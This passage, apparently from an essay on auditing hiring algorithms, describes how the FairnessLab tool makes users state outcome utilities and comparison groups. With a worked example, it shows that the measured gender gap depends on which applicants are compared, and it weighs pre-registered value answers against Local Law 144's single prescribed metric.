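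Users of FairnessLab, a tool by Corinna Hertweck, Joachim Baumann and colleagues, state their values more directly. They specify how much each outcome benefits or harms the people affected, which people to compare, and what counts as a just distribution, such as equal benefits or the best possible result for the worst-off group. Suppose selection is worth 1 to a qualified applicant and 0 to an unqualified one. The average benefit is 0.40 for all men and 0.36 for all women, but 0.80 for qualified men and 0.60 for qualified women. The gap is 0.04 in the first comparison and 0.20 in the second, so the result still depends on which people the user compares.

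Such guides only move the value judgment from the choice of metric to the answers, and a user who knows which metric they want can work backward to the answers that produce it. But an answer such as "we care most about qualified applicants whom the tool rejects" is easier for an applicant or a judge to challenge than the name of a metric, provided the auditor writes down the answers before seeing the results and publishes them. Local Law 144 settles the judgment for every employer by prescribing one metric, which prevents each company from choosing a metric that makes its tool look fair but also commits them all to one that does not account for qualifications.
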